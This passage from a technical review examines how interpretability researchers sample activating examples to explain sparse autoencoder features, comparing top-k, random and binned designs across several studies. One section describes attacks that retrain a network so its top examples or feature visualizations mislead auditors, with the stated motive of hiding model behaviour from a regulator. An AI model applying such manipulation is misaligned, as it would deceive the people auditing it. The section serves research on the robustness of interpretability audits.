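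This protection is incomplete. Suppose someone removes every passage with Arabic script from a corpus of 10 million tokens. The Arabic-script feature is active on up to 0.16% of tokens, and 19% of these are not in Arabic script, so up to about 3,000 active tokens could remain. The true number would be lower because some of these are punctuation inside Arabic passages, but it could easily be enough for a top-40 sample. The explainer would then describe whatever the remaining tokens have in common. Most of their activations would be weak, but a researcher with only this corpus couldn't know that the feature responds far more strongly to Arabic script.

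Researchers disagree about whether top examples suffice for sparse features. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), a study of neuron descriptions in vision models, suggests that highly activating inputs might describe sparse features better than ordinary neurons, because sparse features more often have a single meaning. Golimblevskaia and colleagues share this premise but consider top examples especially sensible for ordinary neurons, whose activations are noisy. For sparse features, they prefer to sample the whole activation range to capture the broader concept. Both approaches should find a meaning that stays the same at every activation strength, but only the wider sample can show whether it does, so the single-meaning premise is a weak reason to use only top examples.

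Bolukbasi and colleagues did not test sparse features, and they studied one summary per sentence rather than activations at each token, so their percentages don't apply to sparse features. Their main recommendation, to check an explanation on several datasets, still applies, because a top-k sample from one corpus cannot show what a feature does in another.

### Features that never activate on a corpus

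No sampling rule can select text that the corpus doesn't contain. When Paulo and colleagues ran their 131,000-feature autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B on RedPajama, a large web-text dataset, 15% of the features (roughly 20,000) never activated. On the Pile, which is closer to the autoencoder's training data, only 1% (roughly 1,300) never activated, with the same input length of 256 tokens. The share of features active fewer than 200 times also fell, from 30% on RedPajama to 15% on the Pile.

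Larger autoencoders may be more sensitive to the corpus. In an autoencoder with 16,000 features on the same model, only about 10% were active fewer than 200 times on RedPajama. Paulo and colleagues suggest that the larger autoencoder learned more features specific to its training data.

Median explanation scores barely differed between RedPajama and the Pile. This offers limited reassurance, because the medians leave out features that never activate, which get no explanation and no score. The pipeline also takes its test snippets from the same corpus as the explainer's examples, so an explanation that fits only that corpus can still score well. For example, the song-title explanation for neuron 221 might have done well on other Quora questions and failed on every other dataset.

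*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* handles inactive features in two ways. It samples more features than it needs, drawing 300 for the language model Pythia and 2,000 for another model, Apertus, to obtain 250 active ones. When it compares four corpora, it uses only features that are active in all of them. This makes the comparison fair but excludes the features for which the choice of corpus matters most.

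A feature that never activates on a corpus may still activate on other inputs. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) tested this on features that had never activated on a dataset. The researchers first used two methods to identify words that each feature promotes or suppresses in the model's output. For each feature, they then had the language model Gemini write 150 sentences based on the resulting descriptions, and made another 1,450 sequences by combining the words at random.

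Of the unused features from the residual stream, the main channel that carries information between a model's layers, 62% (491) activated on at least one prompt. Only 9.1% (85) of the unused features from the MLP layers, which process each token separately, did so. The first result shows that features often lack examples because of the corpus. However, most of the prompts were random strings of words, so a feature that responds to one may still never activate on ordinary text.

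### Text stronger than anything in the corpus

Even when a corpus has plenty of examples of a feature, the strongest may activate it far less than other text could. De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained a system to generate text that activates a given direction. They tested it on 512 features of an autoencoder with 131,000 features, generating eight texts for each feature and keeping the best. The best texts activated 89% of the features. For 78%, the activation was at least half the highest found in a 10-million-token corpus, and for 31% it exceeded that maximum.

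For nearly a third of these features, then, the highest activation in the corpus was below the highest the feature can reach. Adding generated text to the ranking would also widen equal-width bins and could leave many of them without natural text.

Generated text isn't necessarily a better guide to a feature's meaning, though. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) found in *Don't trust your eyes* that pictures generated to activate a unit take largely different paths through an image network than natural photographs do. If something similar is true of language models, a feature's very strong response to generated text might reveal little about how it works on text that people wrote, which is where the corpus maximum comes from.

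### Changing a network to change its top examples

Someone who can alter a network may also be able to change its top examples. *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* (Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for altering a convolutional network, a common type of image model, so that different inputs activate a neuron most strongly. These inputs can be images from an existing dataset. According to *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024), the 2023 paper's experiments showed that further training can manipulate the top natural images arbitrarily.

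Other attacks affect only generated pictures. Geirhos and colleagues gave an image network a small circuit that distinguishes natural photographs from pictures generated to activate a unit. With this circuit, the picture generated for a unit that responds to feathers in photographs could show a doughnut. Applying the trick to the whole last layer reduced the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. The unit responds normally to photographs, so its top dataset examples would still show feathers. Reading dataset examples therefore protects against this attack but not against the method of Nanfack and colleagues.

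Top-k samples are easy to manipulate because they contain so few contexts. An attacker who made 40 misleading contexts activate the invented feature most strongly would control the entire top-40 sample, but a random nonzero sample would usually include none of them. To mislead a reader of random samples, the attacker would have to change what the feature responds to over much of its range, which would probably be harder without affecting the network's behaviour.

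Geirhos and colleagues suggest a possible motive for such an attack, which is that a company might want to hide some of its model's behaviour from a regulator. They don't know whether this will become realistic. The evidence also comes from image networks whose units the attacker could inspect. In a language model, an auditor could train a new autoencoder after the attack, so the attacker would have to manipulate the top examples of features that did not yet exist.

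## What weak activations mean

Top-k samples leave out nearly all of a feature's weak activations. This matters little if weak activations are noise, but a lot if they contain information about the feature that strong ones don't. Weak activations have three main interpretations, and the evidence suggests that each is sometimes right.

### Three readings and what they predict

A weak activation may mark a weaker or partial case of the same concept. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge might respond strongly to the bridge's name and faintly to other landmarks in San Francisco. Activation strength could also represent how likely the concept is to be present, given the text so far. In either case, the examples should move gradually away from the core concept as activations weaken, and the feature should push the model's output in the same direction at every strength. Top examples would lead to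 a description that is correct but too narrow. This favours equal-width bins, which let an explainer see several activation levels and judge how far the concept extends.

Weak activations may instead come from a different concept that shares the feature. If so, the weak examples should contain a recognisable group of their own that also appears in a fresh sample. A top-k sample would miss this group, but the best alternative depends on how strongly the second concept activates the feature. The invented feature has 10,000 activating contexts, of which the explainer reads 40. If the second concept makes up a fifth of the contexts in the lowest tenth of the activation range, a random nonzero sample will include about five examples of it on average, and equal-width bins will include fewer than one. If it instead accounts for all of the roughly 116 contexts with strengths between 4 and 5, equal-width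 bins will include about four examples and a random sample about 0.5 (40 × 116 / 10,000).

The remaining possibility is noise from an imperfect autoencoder. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a learned feature may lie at a slight angle to the direction it should match. If the angle is $\theta$, text that contains the concept with strength $s$ produces a response of $s\cos\theta$. Text without the concept can still produce a response of $r\sin\theta$, where $r$ is the size of its component in the direction the feature tilts towards. If $\theta$ is 15 degrees and both $s$ and $r$ are 10, the responses are 9.7 and 2.6. A bias of −1 reduces them to activations of 8.7 and 1.6, so the unrelated text appears as a weak example. A bias of −3 would remove it, but the feature would then not activate on the concept at strengths below about 3.1.

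If weak activations are noise, it makes sense to use top-k or activation-weighted samples, or to draw at random above a cutoff. Weak examples would take up space in the sample and might make the explainer's description vaguer.

It can be hard to tell whether weak activations come from noise or from a second concept. The weak examples will all show the same concept if the feature tilts towards a single other concept, and will have little in common if it tilts towards many directions at once. Training another autoencoder on the same model should help to separate the two cases, because an accident of training is unlikely to recur in the same form. Even a perfect autoencoder might not remove all unrelated activations. Templeton and colleagues point out that overlap between the language model's own directions can cause interference, in which case the weak activation correctly reflects something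 that happens inside the model.

### The Arabic-script feature

The Arabic-script feature is a good test case because a program can recognise its subject. Bricken and colleagues built a proxy, a numerical score for how strongly a piece of text $s$ indicates Arabic script:

$$\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{Arabic script})}{P(s)}$$

The numerator measures how common $s$ is within Arabic-script text, and the denominator measures how common it is in the whole dataset. A token scores zero if it is equally common in both. If it occurs only in Arabic-script text, it scores about 6.6 with natural logarithms, because such text makes up 0.13% of the training tokens.

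The team used this proxy to calculate the earlier shares of Arabic script, 25% among the weakest activations and 98% among strong ones. The 25% is about 190 times the share of Arabic script in the training data, though it is usually taken as a sign of noise because the other three-quarters of the weakest activations are on something else. Weak activations of this feature are therefore poor evidence that a particular token is Arabic, but they are far from random.

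Some of the remainder may come from related concepts. The same autoencoder's Hebrew script feature also responds weakly to other things, especially other languages written in non-Latin scripts. If the Arabic feature behaves similarly, some of its weak activations would come from text in other non-Latin scripts.

Bricken and colleagues also trained a second one-layer model from a different random starting point, with its own autoencoder, and found a closely matching Arabic-script feature. The two features' activations had a correlation of 0.91 across about 41 million tokens, but the second feature was more specific to Arabic at activation strengths between 0 and 1. This suggests that some of the first feature's weak activations are noise from one training run rather than part of the concept. Because both the language model and the autoencoder differed, the comparison can't show which is responsible.

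### Counting activations and weighting them

The overall figure of 81% Arabic counts every active token once, however weak its activation. Bricken and colleagues also plotted the activations weighted by strength, so that a token with activation 5 counts five times as much as one with activation 1. By this measure, most of the feature's activation comes from Arabic script.

To see how much weighting by activation can matter, suppose that Arabic tokens have an average activation of 5 and the other active tokens an average of 1. The 19% of active tokens that are not Arabic would then supply only 4.5% of the total activation (0.19 out of 4.24). The share of active tokens measures how often an activation indicates Arabic script, while the share of total activation measures how much of the feature's output comes from Arabic script.

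In the one-layer model, weighting by strength approximates a feature's effect on the model's predictions well, because the feature's contribution to the output scores is proportional to its activation, apart from a normalisation step. The team also checked the effect directly by setting the feature to zero and seeing which predictions got worse. In examples from the top of the activation range and from about half that strength, the feature helped the model predict Arabic script, with larger effects at higher strengths. The only tokens it made less likely were punctuation marks shared with other scripts. We would expect this if weaker activations mark the same concept, but half strength is still well above the range where most activations are on text that isn't Arabic.

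### Specificity ratings for features of Claude 3 Sonnet

Most features have subjects that no simple program can recognise, so Templeton and colleagues used a language model as the judge. They chose four features of Claude 3 Sonnet, which respond to the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, popular tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. They drew roughly 1,000 activations of each feature and asked Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, to rate how well the text matched the feature's description:

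| Rating | Relation between the description and the text |
|---|---|
| 3 | The description cleanly identifies the activating text |
| 2 | It fits the activating text only loosely, or fits nearby text |
| 1 | It is vaguely related, or fits text that is not near the activating text |
| 0 | It is irrelevant to the whole context |

For all four features, text with strong activations consistently matched the description, but the features became less specific as activations weakened. The Golden Gate Bridge feature's strongest activations were almost all for the bridge itself, while weaker ones also included other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. The concept seems to widen gradually, and Templeton and colleagues report that weak activations are often still somewhat related to the description.

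The rubric helps separate related examples from irrelevant ones. A different landmark in San Francisco would probably receive a 1 or 2, and an unrelated text a 0. But the rubric can't distinguish noise from a second concept. If every weak example of the bridge feature were about sourdough bread, the ratings would be as low as if the examples had nothing in common, although a reader would easily notice the pattern.

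The decline in ratings also depends on the description. A description based on strong examples will fit strong examples best, whatever the weak ones mean. Changing "the Golden Gate Bridge" to "famous bridges and San Francisco landmarks" would raise the ratings of many weak examples without changing the feature. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that a slightly wrong interpretation may cause more visible errors at low activations. They also chose the four features for being easy to interpret, so the ratings may give too favourable a picture of features in general.

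*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a similar pattern in models that sort text into categories such as world news and business. One feature's strongest examples are about nuclear weapons, including a phrase about building atomic bombs. Its weaker examples, with activations between 1.58 and 2.02 on an axis marked up to 3, concern international conflict more broadly, such as sending troops to Afghanistan and Iraq. The subject has therefore already widened around the middle of the range. Another feature responds most strongly to the Space Shuttle, but between 1.94 and 2.82 on an axis marked up to 8, only some of its examples are about spacecraft. The study describes noisier, less focused low activations as common, but these two illustrative features don't show how common each pattern is.

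### Ordinary neurons: how much effect the top inputs have

More detailed measurements exist for ordinary neurons in image models. These neurons often have several meanings and respond to many more inputs than sparse features do, so the figures don't apply to sparse features directly. But the measurements still test whether strong activations account for most of a unit's effect, a common assumption behind top-k sampling.

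Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, studied ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs. They switched off one neuron at a time by setting its activation to zero and measured the change in the network's accuracy and loss on each of the 50,000 validation images of the ImageNet dataset. The impact $I_k(x)$ of neuron $k$ on image $x$ is the average of these two changes, each expressed as a fraction of the network's total. They then ranked the images from the strongest activation to the weakest and calculated the share of total impact that comes from the top fraction $\beta$:

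$$TI_k(\beta) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{\beta |D|} |I_k(x_{(i)})|}{\sum_{x \in D} |I_k(x)|}$$

Here $D$ is the set of images and $x_{(i)}$ is the image with the $i$-th strongest activation. If every image had the same impact, the top 10% would account for 10% of the total.

The table shows the averages Oikarinen and Weng found. For comparison, the last column gives the share of total activation that comes from the invented feature's strongest contexts.

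| Most activating images | Impact, first layer | Impact, last block of layers | Impact, all layers | Total activation, invented feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% (15 images) | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% | 0.27% |
| 0.2% (100 images) | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| 2% | 2.7% | 14% | 10% | 10% |
| 10% | 12% | 39% | 31% | 33% |
| 50% | 55% | 85% | 77% | 85% |

An explanation based on the 15 strongest images, the number one earlier method used, therefore covers about 0.25% of the average neuron's impact. Oikarinen and Weng conclude that impact is spread fairly evenly across inputs. This describes the first layer well but is less accurate for the network as a whole, where each of the top 100 images has on average more than seven times the effect of a typical image. Strong activations matter more individually, but there are too few of them to account for much of the total.

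The figures for all layers are close to those for the invented feature, whose strengths fall off exponentially. This would make sense if a neuron's effect were roughly proportional to its activation and its activations had a similar distribution, although the match may be a coincidence. For a sparse feature, the equivalent calculation would cover only contexts where the feature activates, because setting a zero activation to zero has no effect.

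The measure adds up absolute values, so it counts changes that harm the network's predictions as well as changes that help them. Noise that shifts predictions slightly on thousands of images would also count. The measure therefore shows that weaker activations affect the output, but not that they do anything useful.

### Different concepts at different strengths

Oikarinen and Weng found that neuron 136 in the last block of ResNet-50 responds to snow and skiing at high strengths and to dogs and similar animals at lower ones. Explanations based on the top images mention only the snow. "Snow" would be a poor description of the neuron's weaker activations, even if one argued that dog sleds connect the two subjects into a single concept. Neuron 140 is more consistent and responds to different kinds of birds at different strengths.

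Their own method describes a neuron as a weighted sum of up to ten concepts, fitted to its activations on all training images. They tested each explanation by using it to predict activations on new images. For the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, predicted and actual activations had an average correlation of 0.38 with the best version of the method and 0.19 with the best earlier method, which used only top images. So the lower activations contain a pattern that an explanation can capture. However, the new method used several concepts and the earlier one a single label, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the extra concepts and how much from covering the whole range of activations.

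*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) divides each neuron's nonzero activations into five ranges using k-means clustering, which groups similar values together. It avoids percentile boundaries because these can split activations that belong to the same concept. For each range, the method searches for the combination of up to three labelled concepts, such as "black or blue or sky", that best overlaps with the parts of the images where the neuron's activation falls in that range.

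The lowest range usually had no recognisable subject. In ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, the search often returned colours and very common concepts, and it returned the same default labels for networks that nobody had trained. La Rosa and colleagues call ranges with these labels unspecialised. Among 128 randomly chosen neurons, they found the following shares:

| Activation range | Lowest | Second | Middle | Fourth | Highest |
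|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unspecialised | 93% | 37% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

This strongly supports treating the very weakest activations of these neurons as uninformative, but that no longer holds by the middle range, where default labels have almost disappeared. In another network, whose activations could be negative, the middle of the five ranges contained the values near zero, and 95% of those middle ranges were unspecialised, compared with 5% at either end. Default labels therefore seem to go with closeness to zero rather than with low rank.

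La Rosa and colleagues found evidence, above the lowest activation range, both for a single concept that broadens as activation weakens and for separate concepts at different activation levels. One neuron responded to streets in increasingly specific settings as its activation rose. In many cases, lower activations covered the surroundings of an object and higher ones covered the object itself. Another neuron's ranges matched a windmill, a closet and an amusement park, which have no obvious connection.

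About 85% of neurons responded to unrelated concepts in at least one activation range. Earlier researchers had found this for 31% of neurons in the highest range. Some of the increase must come from checking more ranges. If a neuron had an independent 31% chance of responding to unrelated concepts in each of five ranges, 84% of neurons would do so in at least one. Real ranges are not independent. La Rosa and colleagues also warn that their judgements of which concepts are related are subjective. The other 15% are perhaps more informative, because they show that even ordinary neurons sometimes respond to related concepts at every strength.

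Finally, the team masked the activations in one range at a time and counted how often the network's prediction changed. Masking any one of the four higher ranges changed between 11.6% and 13.8% of predictions. Masking only the top 0.5% of activations changed 12.9%, so a small number of strong activations had about as much effect as a whole lower range. Masking the lowest range still changed 9.7%, even though that range rarely had a recognisable subject. This may be because later layers rely on a steady background of small activations, and removing it disturbs them even if it carries no information about the image.

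### When an unrelated-looking activation has a pattern

Weak activations can be related to a feature's subject even when they seem not to be. Bricken and colleagues studied a feature for DNA sequences, using a proxy that treated DNA as a run of the letters A, C, G and T. At lower strengths, the feature was often active where the proxy found no DNA, which made it look less specific. But when the team examined a grid of random examples at several activation levels, they found that the feature was right in all but two of the cases where it disagreed with the proxy. Most of these cases were DNA sequences that the proxy missed, for instance because they contained spaces.

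The feature also responded to the characters that introduce the DNA letters in "5'-TCT". This early activation was useful, because switching the feature off made the model worse at predicting the sequence that followed. Someone who looked only at the active characters would probably have called it a mistake.

Templeton and colleagues give a subtler example, a transit feature that responds strongly to trains, ferries, tunnels and bridges, and weakly to mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for certain parts. The connection may be the idea of passing through something, which a reader who expects vehicles could easily miss. But a determined reader can find a connection between almost any two texts. A better test would be to write down the broader description and check whether it predicts which new texts activate the feature weakly.

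The number of weak examples also matters. If a second concept accounts for one in five weak activations, someone who reads ten weak examples has only about a one-in-three chance of seeing that concept three or more times. In 40 weak examples, it would appear eight times on average. A handful of weak examples that seem to have nothing in common is therefore little evidence that the whole weak range is noise.

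### How much a cutoff discards

An explainer might reasonably ignore weak activations that have little effect, even if they have a meaning. Templeton and colleagues take this view of very weak activations, and report that rounding activations below a threshold to zero can make features more specific without substantially increasing the autoencoder's reconstruction error. TopK autoencoders apply a similar cutoff by design, keeping only the largest activations at each token.

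Templeton and colleagues saw no substantial increase in error when they rounded activations below their threshold to zero, so these weak activations probably don't add up to much. On average, up to 300 features are active per token in Claude 3 Sonnet. If 200 of them had an activation of 0.5 and their directions were at right angles, together they would move the reconstruction by 0.5 × √200, or about 7, as far as a single feature with an activation of 7. Rounding them to zero would therefore have caused a large error. Templeton and colleagues mention the result only briefly, without figures, and a small reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a small change in the model's behaviour.

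Where the cutoff lies makes a very large difference. For the invented feature, the shares below two possible cutoffs are as follows:

| Ignored contexts | Share of contexts | Share of total activation | Share of total squared activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below a tenth of the maximum | 60% | 23% | 7% |
| Below half the maximum | 99% | 94% | 84% |

Ignoring the lowest tenth of the range is fairly cautious when measured by squared activation, which approximates the contribution to reconstruction. Ignoring everything below half the maximum would discard most of what the feature does. A plain top-40 sample discards even more, since its weakest context is at about 60% of the maximum. Evidence that the very weakest activations are noise can justify a cutoff at a tenth of the range, but not a top-k sample.

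A cutoff also changes which activations the explanation describes. If a researcher explains only activations above a tenth of the maximum, a monitoring system needs to apply the same threshold. Otherwise, 60% of the contexts that trigger its alarms would have activations the explanation was not meant to cover.

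## Samples spread over bins of the activation range

An explainer can only describe weak and moderate activations if it is shown some of them. Binning ensures this by reserving part of the sample for each level of activation strength. If the examples stay sorted by level, a reader can also see how their subject changes with activation strength, for instance from the Golden Gate Bridge to other landmarks. This change would be much harder to notice if the examples were in random order.

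Bins can also show how a model behaves at each activation level. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* presents a viewer that groups a feature's activating texts by their highest activation. For each group, it plots the number of texts and the probability that the classifier assigns to each category. For a feature that responds to sports statistics, the classifier gives the sports category a high probability at every activation level. This suggests weak activations also occur in sports articles, although the probability depends on the whole text, not just this feature.

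### The intervals in *Towards Monosemanticity*

Bricken and colleagues used bins to correct a weakness in their earlier work, which had judged neurons mainly by their top-activating examples. Many neurons that seem to have a single meaning in those examples have several at lower activations.

Bricken and colleagues divided the range between zero and a feature's maximum activation into 11 intervals of equal width. Later papers tend not to distinguish these from quantiles, which contain equal numbers of examples. Paulo and colleagues, for example, say they follow Bricken and colleagues in sampling from quantiles. Equal-width intervals give strong activations a far larger share of the sample than quantiles do.

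Elsewhere, *Towards Monosemanticity* defines an interval as the examples whose activations are closest to a given fraction of the maximum. The fractions are evenly spaced, so the intervals are still based on activation strength rather than rank. However, a program that takes a fixed number of nearest examples fills every interval, even when few activations are close to the target fraction. For the invented feature, the ten contexts nearest the maximum would include activations as low as 6.9, three-quarters of the maximum.

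Adam Jermyn, who did the blind scoring, first formed one interpretation of each feature or neuron. He used its examples from all intervals and the output tokens it promotes most. He then scored individual intervals in light of that interpretation, adding up these ratings:

- confidence in the interpretation (0 to 3)
- how well the strongly activated tokens fit it (0 to 5)
- how well the promoted output tokens fit it (0 to 3), with one extra point if some do not fit but their effects are clearly separate in size from those that do
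- how specific the interpretation is (0 to 3)

The maximum score is 14, because the extra point is only available when the output tokens fit imperfectly. Only the second rating, worth five points, directly measures how well the activating examples fit. An interval with no fitting examples could in principle score 9, the most the other ratings can supply, and the team regarded anything above 8 as quite interpretable. But the median feature interval scored 12, so at least half of the feature intervals must have earned three or more points for their examples.

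Jermyn scored an average of only about 2.5 of the 11 intervals for each feature or neuron, so the results describe activation levels across many features better than the full range of any one feature. The interpretations fitted intervals with stronger activations better than those with weaker ones. Jermyn had seen every level before settling on an interpretation, so the poorer fit at weaker activations is less likely to result from a description based only on top examples.

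### The 49 examples shown to Claude

Scoring by hand is slow, so Bricken and colleagues also had the language model Claude 2 write explanations. For each feature, it received 49 examples:

- ten from the top interval
- two from each of 12 other intervals
- five completely random examples from the dataset
- ten in which the feature's most strongly activating tokens appear in other contexts

This procedure therefore used 13 intervals instead of 11. The prompt labelled each example with its interval, gave activations as whole numbers from 0 to 9, and listed the output tokens that the feature most promotes and suppresses. It also included eight worked examples in which people reasoned to an explanation. The team asked Claude for a short answer that did not list specific tokens.

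The ten out-of-context examples can show that an explanation is too broad, which activating examples alone cannot do. Suppose a feature responds to the word "the" only in text about machine learning. Every activating example contains "the", so the explanation "the word 'the'" fits all of them, whether the activation is strong or weak. Ten examples of "the" in other kinds of text, where the feature is inactive, rule that explanation out. The problem is common, since one of the team's larger autoencoders has over a hundred features that respond mainly to "the" in different contexts.

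To test an explanation, Claude used it to predict the activations in 60 new snippets of nine tokens each. The rank correlation between predicted and actual activations was significantly higher for features than for neurons. In a second test, Claude used the explanation to judge whether particular output tokens were ones the feature promotes. It was right 74% of the time on average for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%. The explainer had already seen the ten most promoted tokens, though not the tokens used in the test, so this second result doesn't come from the binned examples alone.

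In a control experiment, the team shuffled the weights of the one-layer model, which destroyed what it had learned, and trained an autoencoder on the shuffled model. The resulting features had a higher median score for predicted activations than those from the real model. Many of them responded to a single token, even in their weakest intervals, which made them easy to describe and predict. Among features that did not respond to a single token, those from the real model scored higher. Consistency across the bins is therefore evidence that a description fits, but not that the feature is interesting.

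### Strongest examples plus a sample of the rest

More recent designs often combine a few top examples with examples from equal-count bins. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) gave the explainer up to ten top examples and five from each quartile of the nonzero activations. Each example contained the active token and up to 32 tokens before it. The explainer wrote a one-sentence explanation of the feature.

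This design makes sense if the strongest examples identify the subject and the quartiles show how far it extends, but it leaves a gap between the strongest examples and the quartile samples. The invented feature's ten strongest contexts all lie above 6.9, while the strongest of five random contexts from its top quartile would average only about 3.7. The range between these values holds about 2.4% of the contexts and a quarter of the total squared activation. If a second concept appeared only in that range, the explainer would probably get no examples of it, whereas equal-width bins would include several.

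*SAE Interprets MoE* (2026), a study of language models that send each token to a few of many specialised subnetworks, gives the explainer ten contexts for each feature. Five are those with the strongest activations, and the other five are random, presumably drawn from the activating contexts. The study found that the top contexts were often so alike that the explainer described their literal wording. The random contexts are meant to steer it towards the feature's more general function. The prompt also includes each token's activation and the output tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses.

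Scores from such designs depend heavily on which features and models a study uses. Delisle and Tan used the same selection rule throughout and measured how often the scorer ranked an active example above an inactive one, with 0.5 as chance. For random features from eight language models, the averages ranged from 0.72 to 0.83 when Alibaba's Qwen wrote the explanations and Mistral's model tested them. For the 100 features with the largest effect on GPT-2's predictions, the average was 0.47, or 0.67 when the two models swapped roles. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) also warns that choices made in generating explanations can affect scores, so it would be a mistake to rank sampling rules by comparing scores from different papers.

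### Quantile groups and a bin for inactive documents

Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, wanted a detector of AI-written text whose decisions people can inspect. They needed reliable descriptions of its features, including some idea of what stronger activation means. They sorted documents by each feature's highest activation, divided the active ones into quantile bins and put the inactive ones in a separate bin. The explainer, a small Gemini model, saw snippets from ten documents spread across the bins and grouped by bin. Each snippet included up to 20 tokens on either side of the token with the highest activation. The model then described the feature in at most 20 words.

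To test the description, the same model read 50 documents and predicted each one's bin. The score was the rank correlation between the predicted and actual bins. This approach suits features whose activation strength varies with something a reader can recognise. If the weak activations are mostly noise, the model will not be able to order documents from the lower bins, even with a perfect description of the subject.

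A description can still score fairly high without tracking activation strength. Suppose there are four quantile bins plus the inactive one, with equal numbers of test documents in each. A description that separates active from inactive documents perfectly, but doesn't distinguish levels of strength, would score about 0.71. With ten quantile bins, it would score 0.5. The 0.7 threshold that Dugan and colleagues apply in many of their comparisons is therefore a demanding test of strength only if there are enough bins.

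Their descriptions do seem to capture something that affects the detector. For features that passed the threshold, the team compared the effects of switching the feature off and of rewriting the text to remove what the description mentions. On peer reviews, the rank correlation between the two effects was 0.78 for the lowest-scoring quarter of features and 0.87 for the highest-scoring quarter.

The prompt marks a token only if its activation exceeds 10% of the feature's maximum, which makes samples from the low bins less useful. If the highest activations per document were distributed like the invented feature's activations, 60% of the active documents would have no marked token. The prompt would show the explainer that these snippets came from a low bin, but not which word activated the feature. The true share could be smaller, since a feature has more chances to activate strongly in a long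 document.

### Drawing only from above the median

Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders*, showed the explainer 16 examples with activations above the median. This is the same as splitting the examples into two bins of equal count and sampling only from the upper one. The choice is reasonable if the weaker half is mostly noise and the stronger half has a consistent subject.

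However, the median is defined by rank and need not fall where the feature's meaning changes. For the invented feature, it is 0.69, or 7.5% of the maximum, so many weak contexts remain. The sample has about a 28% chance of including any context above half the maximum.

The table shows what each design would select for the invented feature. The selection for Bricken and colleagues' design is based on an assumed division into 13 equal-width intervals, with the ten strongest contexts used for the top interval.

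| Design | Active examples | Expected number above half the maximum | Expected number in the lowest tenth of the range | Examples for contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | 34 | about 21 | about 3 | 15 |
| Delisle and Tan | up to 30 | about 10 | about 12 | none |
| *SAE Interprets MoE* | 10 | about 5 | about 3 | none |
| Kurochkin and colleagues | 16 | 0.3 | about 3 | none |
| Dugan and colleagues | fewer than 10 | 0.1 | about 5 | some |

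All five sample more than the top examples, but only the first takes most of its examples from activations above half the maximum while still covering the levels in between.

### How weak examples make explanations vague

According to Paulo and colleagues, examples from every decile can lead to explanations that are too broad to mean much. Top examples tend to produce more concise and specific explanations, but these miss part of the distribution. An explainer has to find something that all its examples share, so a few unclear examples may lead to a very general answer.

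A prompt published by Kurochkin and colleagues shows how an explanation can become too broad. The two strongest of its five snippets contain "said in a statement", with activations up to 29.39. Two weaker ones contain "told" at 4.05 and "Speaking" at 3.48. All five attribute words to a speaker, but the explainer wrote: "Structural elements in discourse, including speech attribution, prepositional phrases, and formal contextual markers." Speech attribution is the right idea, but the other two would fit much ordinary text. The published prompt is slightly abbreviated, so omitted snippets may have contributed to the explanation.

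This explanation still scored 0.84 when a model had to recognise active snippets and 0.76 when it had to recognise correctly marked tokens. Vague descriptions, such as "words and phrases that contribute to a descriptive or observational narrative style", also passed Dugan and colleagues' 0.7 threshold. Scores may therefore fail to show this drawback of binning, particularly to someone who wants a name for the feature.

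Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) argue in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* that many features are interpretable only at high activation strengths. They trained autoencoders whose activations can only be zero or one. These features have no weak or strong examples, so top-k, binned and random samples no longer differ. The features were more interpretable, but reconstruction was worse and more features were active very often without a clear meaning. After an adjustment for how often features are active, ordinary autoencoders scored slightly better. Features therefore seem to keep mixed meanings even when their activations are binary.

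### Small bins and moving edges

Dividing a sample into many bins leaves few examples in each. Suppose half the contexts in a bin fit the feature's main subject and half do not. If the explainer sees two of them, as Claude did for most bins, there is a 25% chance that both fit and the explainer sees no sign of the other half. With five examples, the chance falls to 3%. For a fixed total, more examples per bin means fewer bins, which gives a coarser view of how the meaning changes. Forty examples could fill ten bins with four each or four bins with ten each.

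Bin edges also depend on the corpus. In a corpus without Arabic, the Arabic-script feature would still have a top quartile, and labeling unrelated examples "top quartile" would make them look like good evidence of what the feature responds to.

Bin edges are less stable when the corpus is small. Delisle and Tan set their quartiles on about 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles. A feature active on one token in 10,000 would have about 50 active tokens, or 12 or 13 per quartile. Its ten strongest examples would make up most of the top quartile, so the two parts of the sample would overlap or have too few examples. The test examples came from separate articles but used the same quartile edges, so each bin covers the same range of strengths in both sets, even if the new articles fill the bins unevenly.

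### Labels, activation values and extra top examples

Labeling each example with its bin lets the explainer recognize weak examples. Labels for equal-width bins, which Claude received, show how strong an activation is relative to the maximum, while quantile labels show only its rank. For the invented feature, the "top quartile" covers activations from 1.4 to 9.2, so the explainer may give a fairly weak example the same weight as the strongest one.

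Activation values can solve this problem if they are precise enough. Bricken and colleagues used whole numbers from 0 to 9. Scaling the invented feature's maximum to 9 and rounding to the nearest whole number would give 40% of its activating contexts a 0 even at their strongest token, so the explainer could tell them from inactive text only by their interval label. Kurochkin and colleagues gave values to two decimal places and still got the vague description of speech attribution, so precise values are not enough on their own. It might help to tell the explainer how to use them, for example to name the subject from the strong examples first and then say how far the weaker ones depart from it.

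Extra top examples make a feature's main subject easier to recognise. They make up ten of the 34 activating examples in the prompt for Claude, up to ten of the 30 in Delisle and Tan's prompt, and five of the ten in *SAE Interprets MoE*. But they also bring back the weaknesses of top-k samples, such as sensitivity to duplicates, and the few weaker examples may not be enough to correct the impression the top ones give.

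### Inactive examples as contrast

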